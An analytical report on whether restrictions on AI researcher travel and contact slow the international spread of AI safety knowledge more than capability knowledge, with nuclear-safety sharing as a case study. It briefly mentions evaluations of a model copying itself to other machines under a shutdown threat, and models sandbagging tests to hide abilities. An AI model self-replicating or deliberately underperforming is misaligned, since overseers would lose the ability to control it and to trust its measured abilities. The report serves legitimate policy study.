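# Restrictions on AI researcher mobility and the international spread of safety knowledge

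## What crosses borders and what the restrictions stop

Restrictions on AI researcher mobility are rules by which governments, employers and conference organisers limit where researchers may travel, which countries will admit them, and what they may show or tell foreigners they meet. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have such rules. Their usual purpose is to stop a rival from catching up in a technology both governments regard as strategic.

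The researchers whom these rules hold back also have safety knowledge, such as how to test an AI system for dangerous abilities or how to stop people misusing it. A government may want that knowledge to reach even a rival. RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) starts from the premise that unsafe AI concerns the United States wherever developers build it. It therefore matters whether the restrictions slow the spread of safety knowledge, and whether they slow it more or less than they slow the spread of the knowledge that makes AI systems more powerful. A rule that held back a rival's most powerful systems by two years and its safety methods by two months would seem worthwhile to most people in the country that imposed it. If the delays were reversed, the rival would have strong systems and poor means of controlling them.

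### Safety techniques and capabilities

A capability is something an AI system can do, and the term also covers the methods that let it do more. A safety technique is a method for making an AI system behave as intended, testing it for dangerous abilities, or preventing its misuse.

Tests for dangerous abilities are about as close to pure safety work as the field gets. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of recent models, describes several. In one, a model has to find the errors in a biological laboratory protocol, because such help could lower the technical barriers to making a weapon. Another checks whether a model can install a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision, and a newer version adds a persistent threat to terminate the model. The tester learns something about the model without changing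 it.

A more efficient training method is at the other end. It gets the same performance from fewer chips, or better performance from the same number, but does nothing about how the finished system behaves. RAND gives a similar example, changes to a model's architecture (its basic building blocks) that make it cheaper to build. RAND points out that the resulting systems are no safer, but are easier to build for developers with fewer resources, including Chinese companies under American controls on advanced chips.

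Training from human feedback can improve both a model's safety and its performance. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This can teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and it also makes the model a much better product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses human feedback as its example of a "capability externality", a performance gain that accompanies a safety gain. RAND adds that the method can train a system to favour whatever values the raters hold, whether freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology.

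Safety and capabilities work overlap even in the clear cases. RAND notes that a developer could turn a test of hacking ability into training material for hacking. Bucknall and colleagues describe a subtler problem with elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out a model's best performance and find the upper limit of what it can do. Anyone can reuse these techniques to get more from a model. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, is useful in testing, but it also improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. A few of the cheaper architectures RAND cites drew on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, which researchers pursue largely for the sake of safety.

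Methods can still be classed as safety or capabilities work by their main use, but those that serve both purposes provide little evidence about which kind of knowledge spreads faster. Training with human feedback, for example, is both a safety technique and a capability, so the two reach a new country together.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is what people can pass on in papers, code or model files. Tacit knowledge is unwritten know-how that people learn by working with or talking to those who have it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in their classic study *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, become uninvented. They allowed that some tacit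 knowledge merely "has not been" put into words, while some perhaps cannot be.

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) gives an Iranian example of missing tacit knowledge. Iran's engineers had the materials for uranium centrifuges and plenty of information on how to build them, yet a significant number of the machines went out of balance and disintegrated. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands. At 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, the trace of sweat from a fingertip is enough to destroy a rotor, so the technicians needed fabric gloves. Someone who had worked in a centrifuge plant could have told them this in a sentence. Working it out themselves lost them some centrifuges and probably a few weeks. A lack of tacit knowledge may therefore delay a competent team rather than stop it, and the practical question is for how long.

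Software teams also rely on unwritten knowledge. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how inside organisations, lists the reasons behind design decisions, the memory of past failures and rules of thumb that no one ever records. In AI safety, the ability to recognise a misleading test result is probably knowledge of this kind. A model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test to hide what it can do. Much of the experience needed to distrust a reassuring score probably can't be passed on in a file with the test questions.

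*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economic study of how experts train novices, argues that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret and adapt written instructions, and that novices acquire it by working alongside experienced people. The experts' limited time restricts how much of this knowledge they can pass on. A laboratory that downloads a published safety test but has no experienced people to learn from can therefore run it badly for months.

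### The channels

Codified knowledge moves mainly through papers, code and open model files, which anyone can download. The safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is a small piece of evidence that safety tests cross borders this way. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it names public test sets, including WMDP-Bio for biology and Cybench for hacking. Both came from American research groups, and G42 needed no one's permission to adopt them. Foreigners can also study open Chinese models such as GLM-4.7, a 358-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI.

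People who change jobs carry both sorts of knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues point to Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Knowledge also moved in the other direction, because in 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced the whole field. Carrigan, in a history of nuclear programmes, warns against watching only the experts who leave. Successful programmes almost never recruited foreign experts. They sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Policymakers who worried about Russian weapons scientists leaving paid little attention to the Iranians arriving in Russia for training.

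Visits and conferences are shorter and reach more people. NeurIPS is one of the largest gatherings, where AI companies and experts meet every December to present peer-reviewed research (Baptista, Reuters, March 2026). The 2026 meeting runs in Sydney from 6 December, with official satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). Researchers can also take part online, where they get the talk and the slides but probably miss the conversation afterwards about what went wrong before the experiment worked.

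Private exchanges between laboratories or government testers go into more detail. The American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Because such work can require access to the models and to the testers' own systems, Bucknall and colleagues consider it harder for rivals to cooperate on than drafting shared protocols. Co-authors also exchange drafts, data and advice in private long before a paper appears. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' largest foreign partner, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign author.

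Safety ideas also spread through talks. American and Chinese officials held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and there are also track-two dialogues, in which experts from rival countries meet without speaking for their governments. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reports on one in Venice, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a statement calling for early-warning thresholds and independent audits of advanced systems. Such meetings seem better at spreading priorities than working methods, but they put people in touch who might later exchange methods. They can also lead to joint writing. Two of the Chinese participants Gardels names, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, also appear in the author list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

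### Five kinds of restriction

An exit control is a state's or employer's rule that stops its own people from travelling abroad or makes them ask permission. For example, Chinese border rules that took effect in September 2026 allow the authorities to bar a citizen from leaving after a breach of technology trade rules that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

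Under a visa limit, the destination country refuses, delays or places conditions on a foreigner's entry. NeurIPS advises people seeking financial help to consider travel authorisation requirements before choosing among its three sites.

Export controls can apply to knowledge even when nothing leaves the country. In US law, an export includes the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), calls this a deemed export and treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can include letting a foreign national inspect an item, if the inspection reveals the technology, or an oral or written exchange in the United States or abroad. Berkeley Lab's *Export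 Control Regulatory Agencies*, a staff guide, lists everyday examples such as demonstrations, briefings, site visits and sending non-public data. Whether a release needs a licence depends on the technology and the person's country.

Two exemptions from export control are important here. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology and software once they are available to the public without restriction, whether in a library, on a public website or at an open conference. It also covers a manuscript that an author intends to make public and sends to foreign co-authors or reviewers before publication. The fundamental research exclusion exempts research intended for open publication. But under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a researcher or company that decides to keep results proprietary loses the exclusion, and the ordinary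 controls can apply.

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. It comes with duties, chiefly not to pass the information on. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies, quotes a US federal policy that allows no restriction other than classification on federally funded fundamental research, unless a statute provides for one.

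Conference rules are the conditions that organisers or sponsors set on who may submit, review or attend. In March 2026 the NeurIPS handbook barred people representing institutions under US sanctions from peer review and publication, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). NeurIPS withdrew the rule within days and apologised, but Chinese scientific bodies had already cut off travel funding for the conference, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

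Set against the channels, with US law standing in for export control generally, the five restrictions work out roughly as follows.

| Channel | Exit control | Visa limit | Export control of knowledge | Security clearance | Conference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, code and open model files | No effect | No effect | No effect once public, with narrow exceptions | Blocks classified results only | Can keep a paper out of one venue |
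| People changing jobs | Blocks moves abroad | Blocks entry for work | Employer may need a licence to show a foreign recruit controlled technology | Closes some posts to foreigners and binds leavers to secrecy | No effect |
| Visits and conferences | Blocks attendance in person | Blocks attendance in person | Exempts open conferences, covers laboratory visits | Limits what cleared staff may say | Can shut out particular institutions |
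| Private exchange between laboratories or government testers | Blocks meetings, leaves calls and messages open | Blocks meetings, leaves calls and messages open | Covers controlled technology not meant for publication | Blocks classified material unless both sides have authorisation | No effect |
| Track-two dialogues | Blocks attendance in person | Blocks attendance in person | Covers controlled technology not meant for publication | Limits what cleared participants may say | No effect |
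| Official talks | Little effect, since the state picks its delegates | Little effect, since the host government issues the visas | Governments can authorise what they wish to share | Governments can declassify what they wish to share | No effect |

The top row is nearly empty because few restrictions apply to published work. The exceptions to the publication rule cover some encryption software and ready-to-use files for making firearms, neither of which has much to do with AI safety. If a conference turns a paper away, its author can still post it on a public website the same day. The restrictions mostly affect meetings and private conversations, which tacit knowledge depends on.

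None of the five restrictions distinguishes knowledge by its purpose, either. An exit control applies to researchers regardless of what they know. American export controls depend largely on what the technology is and whether its owner intends to publish it, so a company's secret safety method is not exempt just because it concerns safety. Security clearance requirements may even restrict some safety work more than ordinary AI research, because tests for nuclear, biological or hacking abilities draw on information that governments already guard.

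### Measuring the delay

The safety lag is the time between a safety technique's first use by one country's developers and its first use by another's. The capability lag is the same delay for a capability. Either the United States or China can be the one that lags. RAND observed in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, a safety practice that American policymakers were still discussing.

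A long lag after a restriction is weak evidence by itself that the restriction caused it, because lags change for other reasons. Companies may publish less, or developers abroad may lack chips or not care about the technique. A better test would measure how much the lag changed after the restriction and compare that with the change for a pair of countries the restriction did not affect. Suppose the safety lag between the United States and China grew by six months while the lag between the United States and Britain grew by five. Then the restriction seems to explain at most about one month of the growth, and the rest probably has some common cause such as company secrecy.

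If travel restrictions slow the spread of safety knowledge, they should delay techniques that require hands-on experience more than tests that anyone can download. Equal delays for both would suggest that something else is the cause.

Whether safety or capability is delayed more can depend on whether the increase in each lag is measured in months or as a percentage. In an invented example, the safety lag rises from 12 months to 18 and the capability lag rises from 6 months to 10. The safety lag grows by more months (six against four), but the capability lag grows by a larger percentage (67% against 50%). Months are probably the better unit for anyone worried about accidents, since the risk depends on how long a developer runs a powerful system without the matching safeguard.

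The dates are uncertain because developers often use a method internally before they disclose it, and some never disclose it. An average lag covers only techniques the second country has already adopted, so it leaves out the longest delays. Developers there may also know a technique but choose not to use it, which looks the same from outside as not knowing about it. Or they may invent it independently. RAND expects China's researchers to eventually find most of what American researchers find, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

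## Why restrictions might slow safety knowledge more, less or equally

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers start using a new capability and its safeguard on the same day, and that Chinese developers adopt both six months later. A restriction then raises the lag to nine months for the capability and 12 for the safeguard. Chinese developers would now use the capability for three months without the safeguard, instead of adopting both at once.

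With the figures reversed, the safeguard arrives after 9 months, three months before the capability. The restriction has then delayed the capability by half a year and left no unprotected period. If the restriction adds the same number of months to both lags, the safeguard and the capability both arrive later and the gap between them stays the same. Which case occurs depends on how much each kind of knowledge relies on personal contact, how much the two overlap, and how hard developers will work to get each one by another route.

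### Know-how that written instructions leave out

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simple version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or moves of people. Four of the twelve links Collins traced involved a long-term move.

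In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins later gave an example of what the documents left out. Someone building the laser from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long and the laser would fail. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

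Visits often failed too, because the people who had built the lasers did not fully know why the lasers worked. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. If AI testing is similar, a delegation of officials and policy experts will bring back much less knowledge than one engineer who has run the tests.

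Collins admits that the laser was a favourable case for this argument because the field was new and experimental. But the problem also occurs between countries. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how well sapphire sustains a vibration. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

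The nuclear evidence is more mixed. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Another interviewee thought that a new designer needed five years to become useful. The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* acknowledges that some of this testimony came from people who were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and had an interest in stressing how much their craft depended on experience.

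The book also compares national programmes. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original, which fits the argument about tacit knowledge. But Britain took five years, even though it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. If personal experience were the main constraint, Britain should have been faster than the Soviet Union. It had fewer resources for producing nuclear material, and other parts of the state were slow to release skilled staff, so the dates can't isolate the effect of know-how. MacKenzie also concedes that some of the necessary skills can come from civilian nuclear power, and that a crude weapon might need fewer of them.

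A lack of tacit knowledge delayed Iran's centrifuge engineers but didn't stop them. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis expects the same of weapons programmes in general, with more early failures and higher costs. Know-how can also be built into equipment. PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Well-designed testing software could likewise supply the know-how for some AI safety work.

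Capability work depends on people. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces nearly every significant frontier model back through OpenAI, which drew heavily on staff from Google Brain, and treats the movement of key individuals as a way to transfer knowledge. Research on other industries, summarised in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), finds that limits on mobility materially affect how well firms absorb outside knowledge.

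Safety work may still suffer more from lost contact, because its failures are harder to see. Collins could tell whether a laboratory had learned the technique by whether its laser worked. Capability engineers get similar feedback. If they misunderstand a training method, the model performs badly, and they can keep trying until it improves. Testers who misunderstand a safety test may get a reassuringly low danger score and stop. Trial and error can therefore replace a good deal of missing know-how in capability work, but less in safety testing.

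Restrictions might instead slow safety knowledge less than capabilities knowledge, because companies have strong reasons to hide the training methods that give them a commercial advantage and weaker reasons to hide a safety test. If they publish more of their safety work, capabilities knowledge will depend more on people moving and talking, and a travel restriction will slow it more. The effect probably differs between published safety methods and hands-on testing skill.

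### When safety work also helps capabilities

Some methods, such as training from human feedback, improve both safety and performance, so a restriction delays both gains equally. This overlap also gives governments a reason to withhold safety work they would otherwise share. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research for four dangers a country faces when it cooperates with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage.

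Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for company safety frameworks. They mostly contain what both sides already know, so little can leak. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system is true, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Confirming a known fact rarely makes anyone's AI more capable. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a partner could build a hidden flaw into the checking tools and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

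Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety experiments could also be used to develop harmful systems. Testing software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot is less of a worry because it probably reveals no national secrets.

Evaluations of dangerous abilities are the other difficult area. They draw on guarded information, and anyone trying to build such an ability can use them to track progress. Tests for false or biased answers avoid most of these problems. Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols and verification the easier areas, but they don't advise rivals to avoid the other two.

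Protocols are therefore both the safest area to share and the one that needs the least contact, since two governments can exchange them on paper whatever their visa rules. Evaluations of dangerous abilities need more hands-on skill, and a cautious government has the most reason to refuse to share them. A restriction could leave a rival with up-to-date safety documents but poor testing. Simpler techniques may avoid this problem. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Jeffrey Ding's work on sharing nuclear safety technology, note that early permissive action links (coded locks on nuclear weapons) were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

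RAND recommends that U.S. talks with China start with nontechnical subjects. These include frameworks for managing risk, incident reporting, "red lines" that mark when a system's abilities become a serious concern, and lessons from running a government safety institute. Such talks are less likely to leak technical insights, and the United States could learn from China on some of these subjects. RAND also expects early contact to build the relationships needed for deeper cooperation later.

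Collins's laser study supports the point about relationships. Eleven of the twelve links grew out of earlier dealings or personal connections, one of them through a scientist who had been best man at a wedding. The twelfth began with a letter and was fragile at first. But the study also suggests that talks about risk management would pass on few practical skills. RAND's approach is a sensible way to begin if technical exchanges follow, because without them the knowledge that is hardest to write down will not spread.

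### What developers will pay for

Developers want capabilities because they sell them. Their interest in safety is usually more limited. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common assumption that a developer will give up only a limited amount of a system's usefulness for safety, and will pick the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost.

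If that is right, the same obstacle can delay safety techniques more than capabilities. Suppose a restriction means that engineers must work out a technique themselves when they could have asked a colleague abroad. The company will pay for the extra work if the technique provides an important capability. If it is a safety technique that was barely worth adopting before the restriction, the company may not pay for the work, and the technique would then be delayed indefinitely.

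This argument is good but has limits. Redwood Research itself warns that developers don't always choose safety measures by cost. If a law requires a safeguard or customers insist on one, a company has as much reason to obtain it as to obtain a capability. Some companies would ignore a safety technique even if foreign colleagues explained it for free, so a restriction makes no difference to them. Developers' budgets and chip supplies also limit their pursuit of capabilities. The effect should be largest for voluntary safeguards that take considerable work to learn.

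Higher costs can also favour safety. In the model in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, more expensive computing power is likely to improve safety if safety research needs a growing share of it as systems become more capable. This is an argument for restricting chips rather than travel, though, because travel bans, unlike chip controls, disrupt meetings between safety researchers.

### Theft

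Fuchs reached Los Alamos as a member of the British mission, so the leak came through an authorised exchange with an ally. According to MacKenzie, Soviet scientists still had to do most of the experimental work, but the documents gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. Governments that vet foreign visitors and recruits to AI laboratories are reasonably worried about this sort of case.

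Restrictions on people do not stop network intrusions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its AI development. It also reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had undergraduate degrees from China. A broad rule against Chinese nationals would therefore exclude a large share of the field's top researchers, most of whom have presumably stolen nothing.

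Theft may also spread capabilities more than safety knowledge, since spies and hackers presumably look for model files and training methods before safety tests. A restriction that stops open exchange but not theft would therefore slow safety knowledge more than capabilities. Defenders of restriction can reply that stolen files are less useful without someone to explain them, as the Soviet designers found, so limits on contact would also slow thieves. That is a good case for protecting particular secrets and vetting the people who handle them, but a much weaker one for keeping safety researchers away from conferences.

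### Seat belts and faster driving

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to compulsory seat belts and other safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which offset the benefit. RAND applies the same idea to AI. Better "seatbelts and brakes" might encourage Chinese organisations to use AI for riskier purposes, including military ones, where a somewhat safer but still unreliable system could start a crisis. On this view, a longer safety lag could be a good thing.

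*Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes risk compensation, in which a laboratory builds something more dangerous because it has better safeguards, from crowding out, in which it does less safety work because outsiders have already done some. Either could cancel part of the benefit of sharing safety knowledge, but theory alone is not enough to determine how much.

Risk compensation depends on the developer already having been cautious. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore what happens when every company learns of a safety breakthrough. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, the post that introduced it, predicts less compensation when companies already operate close to the highest performance they can reach. Such companies have little room to speed up, so most of the improvement goes into safety.

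If Chinese developers already pursue capabilities as fast as they can, regardless of risk, safeguards won't make them much more reckless. If they are holding back out of caution, they care about safety and will probably work to obtain safeguards even under a restriction. RAND's worry is most convincing for military uses, where a government might refuse to deploy a system until it seemed controllable.

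### A lead that buys time

The most important argument for restriction is that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down to make its systems safe. Economic models support this premise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues showing how the value of being first can weaken the incentive to be safe. A leader who doesn't fear being overtaken should feel less of this pressure.

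The opening example assumed that a capability and its safeguard appear together. Suppose instead that the Americans need four more months to develop the safeguard. With both lags at six months, each country runs the capability without the safeguard for four months. If a restriction raises the capability lag to nine months and the safety lag to 12, China's unprotected period grows to seven months. The Americans could shorten that period by using their longer lead to finish the safeguard sooner, but they would have to finish it more than three months sooner to make the period shorter than it was before the restriction. That is possible, but it requires companies to spend most of the extra time on safety, which travel and visa rules don't oblige them to do.

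There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they are ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead.

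This evidence is weak. The preregistered hypotheses failed, and the effect of race position came from a later exploratory analysis. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The effect appeared only when both players had just chosen safely. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The game also put the risk on the player who took it, whereas an AI accident could hurt other countries.

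Even at face value, the result doesn't clearly favour restriction, because a rule that widens the knowledge gap may make the leader more careful and the follower less so. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), which models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, examines how far they cut corners on safety depending on their relative knowledge, how much performance they lose by being safe, and how hostile they are to each other. Restrictions on researchers are meant to change relative knowledge, but they could easily increase hostility.

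Mobility restrictions may also leave each side knowing less about what the other can do. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for two competing firms to keep to a careful pace. If the leader can't tell how far ahead it is, it may not feel it has time to spare.

A secure lead might make sharing easier, though. The British laser laboratories were guarded with each other because they were competing, and one scientist told Collins that he always told the truth "but not the whole truth". The most helpful laboratory was a government one, so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them. An American company with a two-year lead might likewise be more willing to teach a Chinese company how to test its models, but it would still need to be able to meet the Chinese engineers.

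## Sharing nuclear weapon safety with rivals

Nuclear powers had to decide whether to share safety knowledge with rivals long before AI companies did. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion could start a war that spread far beyond the country whose weapon exploded, so each nuclear power has a selfish reason to want its rivals' weapons to be safe. The United States shared safety knowledge with some rivals but not others. Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, tried to explain why by comparing four American decisions between 1961 and 2007, using archives and 20 interviews.

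American officials told the Soviet Union about a way of locking nuclear weapons in the years around the Cuban missile crisis. In the 1990s they withheld more advanced devices from China, even though relations with China were much better than relations with the Soviet Union had been, so friendliness doesn't explain these decisions very well. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the complexity of the device matters as well as the politics.

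### Simple locks and complex ones

The first permissive action links (PALs) on American nuclear weapons, in the early 1960s, were electromechanical switches that kept the weapon from arming until someone entered a single four-digit code. For some bombs, the crew entered it on a controller in the cockpit.

An engineer who hears that much has most of the information they need. Soviet designers already knew how to build coded switches, and they could decide where to put them in their own weapons without telling anyone how those weapons worked.

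Later PALs use longer codes and lock up after a few wrong guesses. Designers also build them deep into the weapon, so that a thief trying to bypass the lock would have to take the warhead apart and would probably ruin it. The lock has to work with the warhead's other safety devices and survive the same fires and plane crashes. An American engineer who didn't know the layout of a Chinese warhead could therefore give only general advice about fitting one. A useful description of an American lock would also reveal something about American warheads, and perhaps about how to defeat their locks.

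The country receiving the help also worries that foreign engineers might learn where its weapons are vulnerable, or might supply a lock with a hidden way to disable the weapon.

Ding's theory is that sharing complex safety devices requires tacit knowledge and trust, which engineers develop through regular contact. A government can pass a simple device to an enemy whose engineers it has never met, but it will share a complex one only if engineers on the two sides already work together. If the theory is right, restricting contact hinders the spread of complex safety ideas much more than simple ones.

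### Four American decisions

| Recipient | Years | What the United States could share | Contact between weapons engineers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | The idea of a simple PAL | Very little | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex devices | Growing, but on restricted subjects | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Little | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex methods for keeping warheads safe and secure | Regular | Shared |

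The Americans told the Soviet Union about PALs in a public speech, in a direct briefing, and at a 1963 meeting of Pugwash, an informal network of scientists and public figures from rival countries. None of this required anyone to visit a weapons laboratory. President Kennedy had ordered the locks for nuclear weapons in Europe only in June 1962, so the idea reached the Soviet Union at about the time the Americans first used them. The episode doesn't give a safety lag in the strict sense, because it doesn't show when Soviet engineers fitted comparable locks.

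China asked for PALs well before the period Ding studied. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 and brought back a Chinese request for help with PALs. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused because they said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak, because the treaty's ban on helping others make weapons covers only help to non-nuclear states, and China counts as a nuclear state because it tested a weapon in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff.

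The refusal may not have kept PALs out of China for long. By 1994 Los Alamos suspected that Russia had helped the Chinese with them. If so, China got the safeguard anyway, and the United States lost the chance to learn how well it worked.

Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998, and Washington withheld complex safety devices from it too. This fits Ding's theory, since American and Pakistani weapons engineers had little contact. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more serious rival explanation in this case. It doesn't recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, so a lawyer could reasonably object that helping to make a Pakistani warhead safer was also help with the warhead.

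Russia got much more through the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, an agreement it signed with the United States in 1994. Under the agreement, American and Russian specialists worked on storing warheads safely, detecting tampering, responding to accidents and monitoring the ageing of high explosives. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes one project in which engineers at a Russian automation institute developed a system for tracking warheads in storage and in transit, and built a facility to test it. Specialists from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, evaluated the design and test results with them. The system used only Russian technology, so the Russians didn't have to trust American hardware near their weapons, but they still benefited from working through the problem with people who had faced it before.

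The project stopped just short of a full test in December 2008. By then the agreement had lapsed. Pregenzer says it lapsed in 2005, though Ding counts the exchange as lasting until 2007.

### What the visits to and from China achieved

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, was involved in much of the Chinese case and had wanted it to turn out like the Russian one. His account is valuable for its detail, but he is defending a programme he helped to create.

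Some of the clearest results came from long visits on civilian subjects. From 1984, the year China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, American laboratories trained Chinese scientists in safeguards, the measurements and record-keeping that show whether nuclear material has gone missing. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had completed extended visits to the Los Alamos or Brookhaven laboratories. According to Hecker, this group formed the foundation of China's safeguards system. They also set up accounting for nuclear material, starting with the country's two nuclear power plants.

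The Americans learned from the military visits what China's weapons lacked. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that the Chinese had designed their warheads mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling for safety. The warheads didn't appear to meet the standard of one-point safety, under which an accidental detonation at any single point in the explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. When Hecker visited a civilian institute in Beijing that March, he found its safety and security practices "lax or non-existent".

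The Americans had purposes besides helping. Five of them visited the test site in 1990, and their hosts knew that three of the five had links to American foreign intelligence analysis. Officials in either country had some reason to suspect that the other was using scientific visits to collect intelligence.

In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, home of China's weapons laboratory. The hosts listed eight possible subjects for joint work, including lasers, accelerators, shock waves and computational physics, with one entry on proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. They also said they were interested in working on the safety and security of the weapons themselves. Hecker advised Washington to begin with scientific research, because it builds trust, and to include weapon safety.

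### How Washington narrowed the subjects

*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) gives the official version of the exchange, written while Prindle managed Sandia's China projects. The State Department confined the first phase to arms control, nonproliferation and safeguards, but its July 1994 letter allowed other topics later, case by case. A group of officials from six government bodies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Council, reviewed the work. Unlike the Russian programme, this one sent no money abroad and expected each side to contribute.

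Hecker considers the oversight stifling. The Department of Energy also brought in more American laboratories, and the Chinese brought in civilian institutes. Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with the Chinese weapons scientists and could not follow up on the research they had discussed in Mianyang. Under Ding's theory, this was the wrong restriction to impose, because sharing complex safety devices depends on those ties.

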